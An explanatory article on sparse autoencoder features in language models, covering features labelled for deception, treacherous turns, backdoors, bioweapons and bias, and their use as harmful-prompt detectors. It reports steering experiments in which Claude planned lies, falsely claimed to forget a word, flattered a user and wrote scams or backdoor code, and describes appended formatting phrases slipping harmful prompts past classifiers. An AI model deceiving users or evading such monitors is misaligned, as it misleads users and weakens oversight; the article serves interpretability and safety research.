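# Sparse autoencoder features that mix safety concepts with ordinary meaning

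## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means for one to be mixed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that people can understand. One feature may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to Hebrew text, another to errors in computer code. Some respond to lying, biological weapons or racial slurs. These particularly interest AI safety researchers, who could monitor and perhaps adjust them if a model handled dangerous material through a few separate, readable features. But many of these features also respond to harmless text. Whether that is a defect, and what it is a defect of, depends on how features form and on what "mixed" means.

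### From neurons to directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors a model produces as it runs are called its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes the total as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Halfway through the model, the vector for a token therefore holds the combined results of the earlier layers, which the later layers can use.

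The simplest way to read a vector would be one number at a time. In some parts of the model each number is the output of a single neuron, so this would mean asking what each neuron responds to. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

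The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept looks like faint activity in others, an effect called interference. If each concept is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. The group trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged in opposite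 pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A single neuron is then one axis cutting across many directions, which would explain why it responds to several unrelated concepts.

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can also respond to several kinds of input without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on/off neuron and four kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one kind and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training would therefore favour the ambiguous neuron, even though nothing is compressed. So some of the mixing in a model may arise because it lowers the loss.

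### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE looks for the directions. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet is a good one to learn from, since most of the well-known safety features come from it. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector for one token and let the SAE have $F$ features. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature:

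$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot \mathbf{x} + t_i\right)$$

The product measures how well the activation matches $\mathbf{e}_i$, a learned pattern for feature $i$, the bias $t_i$ shifts how good the match has to be, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so that a feature without a good enough match is simply off. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

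$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space, and $\mathbf{d}_0$ is a fixed starting point. The rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + s_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\right)$$

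The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by reducing every strength and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. For example, a top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each token and drops the penalty.

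Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The training loss rewards rebuilding the activations accurately from a few active features, and has no term for meaning or safety. Training can therefore divide a concept such as "violence" along lines no person would choose, if that lowers the loss. It can also split one feature into several narrower ones, or leave a general feature inactive where a more specific one activates instead. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. It is safer to think of a feature as a unit of one SAE's dictionary,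 which may or may not match a unit of the model.

### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features as numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly (Templeton and colleagues display the top 20), and look for what they have in common. With millions of features, people cannot do this by hand, so a language model reads the passages and writes a short description. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language companion to the work on the one-layer transformer, explains that the description is then scored by how well another model can predict the feature's activity from it alone.

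Naming a feature from its strongest examples works well enough to be useful, but the name can mislead in several ways. One is that the strongest examples are not typical. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires most strongly on the bridge but also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

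A feature may also track something that only tends to occur alongside the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that looked like reasoning features because they fired much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded. To suggest why SAEs might be prone to this, they use a simplified model in which an activation consists of one steady cue plus a component that varies with every rewording and so spreads over many dimensions. The sparsity penalty applies to each small piece of the varying component separately, and the share that survives falls exponentially with the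 number of dimensions, while the cue is preserved. They present the model as motivation for the tests, not as an account of how real SAEs train. People often search for safety features in much the same way, by contrasting prompts that contain a concept with prompts that lack it. A feature found by comparing threats with polite requests could track threats, or it could track swearing.

### Checking the name

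The usual first check on a feature is specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, or P(concept | feature fires). Statisticians would call this precision. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features against a written rubric, and almost all strong activations matched the labels. They chose those four for their simple meanings, though, so the result does not carry over to "deception" or "harm".

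Sensitivity is instead the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present, or P(feature fires | concept). A list of activating examples is not enough to measure it, because the list leaves out every passage on which the feature didn't fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature fires on all harmful requests, studying it shows how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on only some, studying it shows only how the model handles those.

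To test whether a feature fires on new text resembling its known examples, researchers gave a language model passages that activate the feature, asked for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many activated it. In a dictionary of a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they examined had very high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation didn't explain the failures. People who compared a sample of the failed passages with the originals judged 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for genuine activating text. Most features did well, but a clean-looking set of examples doesn't guarantee that a feature will fire on similar text.

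Researchers often judge SAE features against linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples, say 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. It learns one weight for each number in the activation vector and adds up the weighted numbers. The labels set the probe's concept in advance, whereas an SAE learns without labels, so somebody has to guess each feature's concept afterwards.

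Neither specificity nor sensitivity shows that the model makes any use of a feature. For that, researchers intervene. Steering means setting a feature's strength by hand while the model runs, or adding a multiple of its direction to the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ scaled to length one and $c$ is the size of the push, negative to suppress. Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge, which is fairly persuasive evidence for the label.

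Other labels do worse when their features are steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were all disclaimers in which an AI says it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Moderate upward steering replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and stronger steering removed them entirely. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the effect on that model could be due to steering disrupting its output in general. Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" without this loss of coherence.

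### Three things that "mixed" can mean

People use "mixed" to describe largely unrelated situations, and much of the disagreement about safety features comes from switching between these meanings.

A feature can track a broad concept that appears in both harmful and harmless text. Embezzlement and surprise parties both involve secrecy, for example. The secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on a passage about black-ops work and on one about an anonymous donation to a synagogue. It may be perfectly specific as a feature for secrecy, and it looks mixed only to someone who wanted a feature for *wrongful* secrecy. Whether a feature counts as mixed therefore depends as much on its label as on the feature itself. Evidence on this comes from reading the text that features respond to and from testing features as detectors, where the harmless cases show up as false alarms.

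A feature can also join unrelated meanings. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "bank" for both the financial kind and the river kind. No broader concept unites the two, and the dictionary may be too small to separate them. The obvious test is to train a larger dictionary on the same model. Ideally, the feature splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", but the larger dictionary may instead just produce a detector for the word "bank". Theory about what the sparsity penalty favours helps predict which will happen.

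In the remaining sense, a feature is mixed in its effects. It can fire on a single, well-defined thing and still feed many other computations, so suppressing it has off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found such effects in Qwen when they suppressed three features together, with labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of the three, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three at once, with the same coefficient, the recipe and the tyre instructions stayed grammatical but had placeholder words in place of content.

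A strict detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 completions when the model was pushed along the feature's direction, and 6 of 2,400 when it was pushed in random directions that distorted the activations equally. The difference is real, but both kinds of push were large, and the random ones also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The top examples of a philosophy-of-mind feature don't suggest any connection to soup, so only interventions can expose this sort of mixing, and they have to include tasks that seem unrelated to the feature.

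### Harm as a subject and harm as conduct

Suppose a newspaper reports a poisoning trial, a user asks a chatbot which poison is hardest to trace, and the chatbot answers. All three texts are about poisoning, but the first is harmless, the second is a harmful request, and the third fulfills it. A harm-topic feature fires on all of them, regardless of who is speaking or why. A harmful-request feature would fire when a user asks an assistant for something harmful, but not on the newspaper report. Confusing the two features makes a model look more dangerous or better protected than it is. Templeton and colleagues warn against overestimating the danger when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They trained their dictionaries on general text without any chatbot conversations, so the dictionaries learned about harm largely from people writing about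 it.

Topic features can still affect what the model does. One broad harm-topic feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, this feature made the largest estimated contribution to the word "cannot" in the reply. Another feature fires on scam emails, and turning it up can make the model write one, despite its training. So a topic feature may be active when the model refuses, when it does something harmful, or when it does neither. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

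Telling these cases apart requires evidence of how the model uses the feature. An attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt, can show whether a topic feature helped the model recognise a request. Comparing a model before and after training that changed its behaviour can show which features changed along with that behaviour.

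## What features labelled deception, danger and bias respond to

Templeton and colleagues found the first large collection of safety-related features in three dictionaries they trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe about twenty of these features in some detail and list roughly ninety in an appendix, under headings such as "Deception and social manipulation" and "Dangerous or criminal behavior".

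The group usually found these features by giving the model a sentence about a concept and noting which features fired most strongly. To screen out features for punctuation or particular words, they kept only those that fired on every prompt in one set and on none in a contrasting set. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. This kind of search shows that a feature responding to the concept exists, but not how typical that feature is or what else activates it.

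For most of the safety features, the published evidence is a steering experiment and a few of the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly. These passages come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research text collections. Like the SAEs' training text, they contain no chat transcripts in Claude's format.

### What sets each feature off

Of the three features that concern computer code, one fires on security vulnerabilities, one on programming errors, and one on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. The group trained the dictionaries on text alone, but Claude also accepts images, so they could check which pictures activated the features. The backdoor feature fired on hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that record what someone types) and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The vulnerability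 feature fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The group chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show the range of things a feature can respond to but not how often it does so.

The features for deception and power-seeking respond mostly to human intrigue. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when a system that behaved well while weak turns on people once it is strong enough. The strongest examples for the treacherous turn feature include a company buyer who pulls a bait-and-switch after the deal is complete, a platform that brings in advertisements after achieving dominance, and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise after the defendant has admitted the charges. A feature for biding one's time fires on a man who kept quiet for nearly ten years and on characters waiting for the right moment to take revenge. A feature for influence and manipulation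 fires on a request for tips on staying on the boss's radar while working from home, and on the advice that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. Of the five features the group presents together under this theme, only the one for self-improving AI has examples about AI, in which people argue over whether machines will ever improve themselves.

The feature for developing biological weapons fires on text that could come from a public-health briefing. The passages mention that biological agents can be extremely difficult to detect, that one might mimic a natural pandemic, and that many disease-causing organisms could serve as weapons. The displayed fragments describe the threat and contain no instructions.

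Some of the bias features respond to slurs and racist claims, and the group kept those examples out of the main text because they were so offensive. They instead showed a feature for awareness of gender bias, which fires on statements that female nurses outnumber male nurses roughly ten to one in the United States, that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men, and that a writer might choose "she" for a dental hygienist. The appendix lists some quite benign features under the same broad heading of bias and misinformation, including one that responds to discussion of women's achievements and another that responds to text debunking myths. One feature listed under the dangers of AI is for *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game, and fires strongly on words about paperclips.

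Perhaps the oddest result came from asking Claude about itself. The group asked four questions ("What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?") and collected the features that fired most strongly, leaving out any that also fired when someone asked about the weather. The top twelve included features for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity; ghosts, souls and angels; being trapped or confined; people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it; employees in service jobs; and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions.

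People can easily read too much into a feature with a frightening label that fires on an innocent question. The list excludes features that were also active on the weather question, so it shows what is distinctive about questions on the model's nature, and much of what people have written about talking machines is science fiction. A feature can also fire strongly without affecting the answer much. On two unrelated prompts, Templeton and colleagues turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The correlation between a feature's strength and its effect was only 0.12. They say it remains unclear how the model uses the features on the list.

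### Turning the features up

The group steered these features by clamping them, which means holding a feature's strength at a set value $v$ on every token. They made the change in the SAE's reconstruction and then added back the reconstruction error, which comes to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - s_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's original strength and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction. Everything the SAE failed to capture therefore stays in place. Templeton and colleagues express each setting as a multiple of the highest strength they had observed for the feature:

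| Feature | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote a C program with a buffer overflow and did not free the memory it had reserved |
| Gender bias awareness | 5× | Completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with "she" and "her", then discussed stereotypes about nursing |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated racist abuse with condemnation of itself |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius |
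| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, while reasoning in writing, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam when the user asked for an email requesting money |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Revealed a word it had claimed to forget |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2× | Answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person |

Clamping the backdoor feature also made Claude write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with a variable named *socket_backdoor*.

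In every case the behaviour moved in the direction the label suggested, which is good evidence that the labels are at least roughly right. It is weaker evidence about ordinary operation, because most of these settings lie well outside the features' normal range. The group usually had to go that far to get interesting results, possibly because they were moving one feature at a time when several related ones would normally fire together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense. The published cases are also single demonstrations on chosen prompts, with no count of how often clamping failed.

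Two of the bias features had more mixed effects than their labels suggest. Without clamping, Claude alternated between "she" and "he" for the nurse. With the awareness feature turned up, it gave the stereotyped answer and then explained that it was a stereotype. The hatred feature similarly produced both abuse and disgust at the abuse. The group describe the response to the hatred feature as unnerving, and suggest some kind of internal conflict between the clamped feature and what the model had learned in training. A more mundane possibility is that people who write about bigotry often condemn it, so a feature for the subject could produce both. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

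When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it said that it had. This was false, because the word was still in the conversation. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Its strongest examples are ordinary: a character in a "terrible quandary", someone torn over an arbitration clause, and an Apple enthusiast who couldn't decide which side he wanted to win a court case. Turning the feature up to twice its maximum made Claude repeat the word and explain that it could not forget information. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also worked. Turning up the secrecy feature, whose examples include the anonymous donor to a synagogue, made the model plan a lie.

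The researchers warn repeatedly against treating these features as evidence that the model is dangerous. They distinguish knowing about lies from lying, and say such features are unsurprising because the model's training text must have included many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They claim only that the features could plausibly be useful for safety, and say their work does not show that any of them is.

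### When the concept is real but broad

These features may respond to harmless examples because, like the secrecy feature, they track broad concepts. This fits much of the catalogue. The company buyer, the platform and the prosecutor all gain something by appearing trustworthy, then change their conduct. Hidden cameras and software backdoors both give someone secret access. The backdoor feature also responds to images, which would be hard to explain if it were tied to particular words.

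The strength of this explanation depends on whether anyone has tested the limits of what a feature responds to. The feature for code errors is the best tested in the catalogue. Templeton and colleagues misspelled "right" as "rihgt" in a short Python program, and the feature fired. It also fired on the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme, but not in walking directions written in English. Division by zero and invalid input to a function made it fire too. "Errors in code" is therefore a reasonable name for the feature, which isn't simply a detector for typos or for Python. No similar tests exist for the treacherous-turn feature. Such tests could compare a broken promise with a kept one, or a betrayal in a novel with a plan to commit one. Without them, the feature's breadth is a guess from a handful of examples.

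The group sees this breadth as a hopeful sign. The vulnerability feature fires both on actual flaws in code and on abstract discussions of security, so an SAE trained on text that only discusses a danger might still catch a real instance of it. For monitoring, though, the feature has a drawback. Like any harm-topic feature, it doesn't separate real instances of a danger from discussions of it.

### When the label is too narrow

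In other cases the problem is the feature's name. Some features appear in the catalogue twice under different names. The main text calls one feature "Treacherous turns", while the appendix calls it "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Another is "Developing biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. Claude wrote most of the appendix descriptions and people wrote some. In both cases the appendix version is milder and fits the displayed examples better. The takeover story and the public-health prose would surprise a reader who had seen only the main-text names, but they are what the appendix names would lead a reader to expect.

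Checks on open models show that the mismatch between a feature's label and what it responds to can be more than a difference in emphasis. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*) repeated the main steps of the Claude work using Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model whose weights Meta has published. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The largest Claude dictionary is about a thousand times as large as each of these. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

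Some features matched their names well. One for regret, mourning and sadness fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and turning it up made the model respond to cheerful prompts with melancholy stories. But a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired on exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas, and a camera's exposure setting. When the researchers turned it down, the model explained photography without the word "exposure", writing "the way a picture looks" instead. The feature seems to respond to the word itself, whether or not the context involves a hazard.

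The feature that gave the paper its title was labelled "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket". A feature for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, didn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself but fired on "drank poison" and "cup of poison". A person searching the labels for features related to poisoning would miss it. The most extreme mismatch was a feature labelled as mentions of climate change, which was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

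Coffee and coffins share some letters but no broader concept, so the charitable explanation that worked for betrayal in the Claude examples doesn't work here. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong, and they don't report how often it does. They also tested no features for deception or social bias, and they used much smaller dictionaries on a smaller model, which may behave differently. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That seems a fair reason not to trust labels without checking them, but it doesn't show how many of the Claude labels would fail the same checks.

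One of their tests applies directly to the Claude catalogue. Layer 18 of Llama has five features whose labels refer to coffee but differ in details such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "cultural significance". The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared the features' responses. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. The Claude appendix has at least seven features from the largest dictionary that concern biological weapons or engineered viruses. Two of them have nearly the same description, which is modifying viruses to make them spread more easily or do more damage. These features may well differ, but a reader couldn't tell how from the descriptions.

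### When the feature is only weakly active

A third possibility is noise. An SAE feature can be slightly active on all sorts of text, and perhaps the harmless cases are just those faint activations. The written rubric that Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus helps to test this. Its scores run from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature has nothing to do with the passage.
- 1: the feature is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
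- 2: the feature is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text around them.
- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

For the four simple features mentioned earlier, the scores fell as the activations weakened. The group suggest several possible reasons. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or a feature might fire weakly on related ideas. The SAE might have separated features imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. Rounding the weakest activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

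Noise can't explain the takeover, the prosecutor or the public-health prose, because those come from the 20 strongest activations of their features. It could explain some of the results on questions about the model itself. The published list for those questions ranks features without showing how close each came to its maximum activation, so the ghost feature may have reached only a small fraction of its maximum.

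Discarding weak activations as noise is also risky. The bias features activate most strongly on blunt racist abuse, and the group notes that weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. A threshold high enough to remove the false alarms may remove the subtle cases that a monitor would otherwise miss.

The rubric also would not show what a safety feature tracks, because the score measures agreement with the description given to the grader. A passage about a company takeover would probably score 3 against "people exposing their true goals" and lower against "an AI turning on its makers". Ronge and colleagues used the same four categories in the opposite direction, writing sentences at each level of relatedness to coffee and measuring how strongly one feature responded to them. The response rose from each category to the next. This is closer to a test of sensitivity, and researchers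 could repeat it for deception with a few dozen sentences.

Readers can examine much of this evidence themselves. The public website Neuronpedia hosts the Llama dictionaries with their labels and example activations, and lets visitors steer the model. The camera-exposure feature is number 14711 in layer 18, and the coffin feature is number 30028 in layer 29. Anthropic's feature browser for Claude 3 Sonnet accompanies the Templeton and colleagues paper, and the treacherous-turn feature is number 29589962 in its 34-million-feature dictionary. For each feature, the browser shows the passages that activate it most strongly, along with random passages from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. Readers can look in the middle and lower bands for uses that the label leaves out.

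### When every feature seems to be about crime

A feature's name can also depend on which texts the researchers had when they named it. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) wanted to filter harmful prompts using SAE features. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the attention output of the first block of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The training data consisted of 1,500 prompts from three collections written to provoke harmful answers and included no harmless text.

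The researchers discarded features with very low average activity, which left 473. GPT-4.1 classed 339 of these as junk because they fired mostly on filler. One junk feature responded mainly to the word "here", which appeared in a stock opening that the researchers had put on all their prompts. The remaining 134 "rich" features fired on meaningful words. To find the subject of each rich feature, the researchers took the prompts containing its ten strongest activations and looked up those prompts' categories of harm. Every rich feature belonged to several categories. Of these features, 131 fell under illegal and dangerous activities, 87 under hate speech and discrimination, and 74 under privacy and data security.

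Aswal and Hudelot attribute this to the especially large number of prompt labels in the illegal-activities category, so it need not mean that the model represents almost everything harmful through a single notion of crime. Some arithmetic supports their explanation. If a third of the prompts belonged to that category and a feature's ten prompts were chosen at random, the chance that at least one came from the category would be $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%, the same share as 131 out of 134. A feature with no connection to crime would then get the label nearly every time. The researchers' list of the strongest words for one rich feature includes "prices", "instructions", "screenplay", "animals" and "cleaning" alongside "vulnerabilities" and "security".

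The researchers then tested the features as a filter on 250 harmful prompts from another collection and 250 everyday queries written by GPT-4.1. Blocking a prompt whenever any of the 134 features fired strongly caught 93% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91% of the harmless ones. Requiring at least eight features to fire on the same token caught 79% of the harmful prompts and blocked 22% of the harmless ones. Features firing together indicated harm more reliably than any single feature did.

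## Testing safety features as detectors of harmful text

Aswal and Hudelot tested their filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The proportions in real traffic are very different, which matters a lot when judging a detector.

### When harmful prompts are rare

Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A feature fires on 95% of harmful prompts and on 2% of benign ones, and 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the feature catches 95 of them. It also fires on 2% of the 99,900 benign prompts, which is 1,998 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

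$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{feature fires})=\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.02\times 0.999}\approx 0.045$$

About 4.5% of the feature's alarms are correct, compared with 98% on a test set that is half harmful. Catching every harmful prompt would raise the 4.5% only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The stricter version of Aswal and Hudelot's filter requires eight features to fire together. By the same arithmetic, about one in 280 of its alarms would be correct.

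A feature like the invented one could still be useful as a first stage that passes 2% of the traffic to a slower, more careful check. It would be a poor basis for blocking users or concluding that a model is misbehaving.

Most studies of detectors report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, it is useful for comparing methods but a poor predictor of how many alarms will be false.

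### Requests about biological weapons

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 research note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. One took SAE features as input, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The other was a linear probe on the raw activations. Both used activations from the middle layer of the model, and the group tested them on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding extra biology text to the dictionaries' training data improved the results on every test set except one they call "human".

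A prompt has many tokens, so the classifier needs a way to combine them. Taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt worked best on the synthetic test sets, where features matched or slightly beat the raw activations. On the "human" set, using only the last token worked better, and with Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than features. The researchers suspect that taking the highest strengths leads to overfitting, because it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt and so more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic data.

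They found one such quirk by reading the classifier's weights. A feature that counted heavily towards "harmless" fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words with headers in italics. In three of the synthetic sets it fired on 10–15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The feature works as a detector of formatting instructions, but the classifier treated it as evidence of harmlessness because harmless prompts in the training data happened to ask for essays.

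The group took 300 harmful prompts and added, one at a time, three endings that made the feature fire, such as a request for an abstract and keywords. Almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. The classifier on raw activations misclassified them too, so it had learned the same shortcut. The researchers also looked for weaknesses by inspecting the raw-activation classifier, but the phrases they found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", rarely caused either classifier to make a mistake.

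Features did better than raw activations when the test data looked very different from the training data. In one test set, the group had translated the prompts into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. On this set, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier reached 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

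The group also trained decision trees, which classify text through a short series of yes-or-no questions. A simplified tree used three features: one for contagious or dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. Vaccine researchers might write about any of these. The tree has no feature for "a request for a weapon", so it detects danger from the combination of subjects. The trees were easier to read than the other classifiers but less accurate.

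A classifier trained only on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the features. Bricken and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they suggest that the sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be, which leaves traces of them in the unreconstructed part. Whatever the cause, a successful feature classifier doesn't show that the dictionary has captured everything relevant to safety. The researchers ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

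### Harmful intent in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a much less favourable result. Their detectors had to identify harmful requests, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can easily learn accidental differences between two sets of prompts. The team expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful features to do well on unfamiliar data, because they thought it would rely on concepts such as danger and violence.

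The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two public collections. Two additions made the task harder. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings that try to get a model past its refusals. Some prompts included an added instruction that made the whole prompt innocuous, such as a request to count the words in the text. The test on unfamiliar data used different collections, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

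Harmless tasks that involve harmful text are a good way to distinguish features for harmful topics from features for harmful requests. If someone asks how many words are in a request for a poison recipe, only the topic feature should fire.

In layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single feature failed to fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data and was almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind. Contrary to the team's prediction, it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data.

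The researchers wondered whether their dictionaries caused the gap to the linear probe, because the training data had included none of the model's own replies in conversation. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new dictionaries on chat data alone worked about equally well, and adding the refusal prompts from the probing task to the training data made no significant difference.

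They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar test data, it scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained dictionary. The SAE therefore discards some information about harmful intent, and the loss hardly affects the score until the prompts change.

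Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs. Early on, they found that one of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training anything, which eliminated a shortcut that the linear probe would presumably have learned. They doubt that SAEs were essential for finding it, though, because others have found such shortcuts by checking which ordinary passages a linear probe scores most highly.

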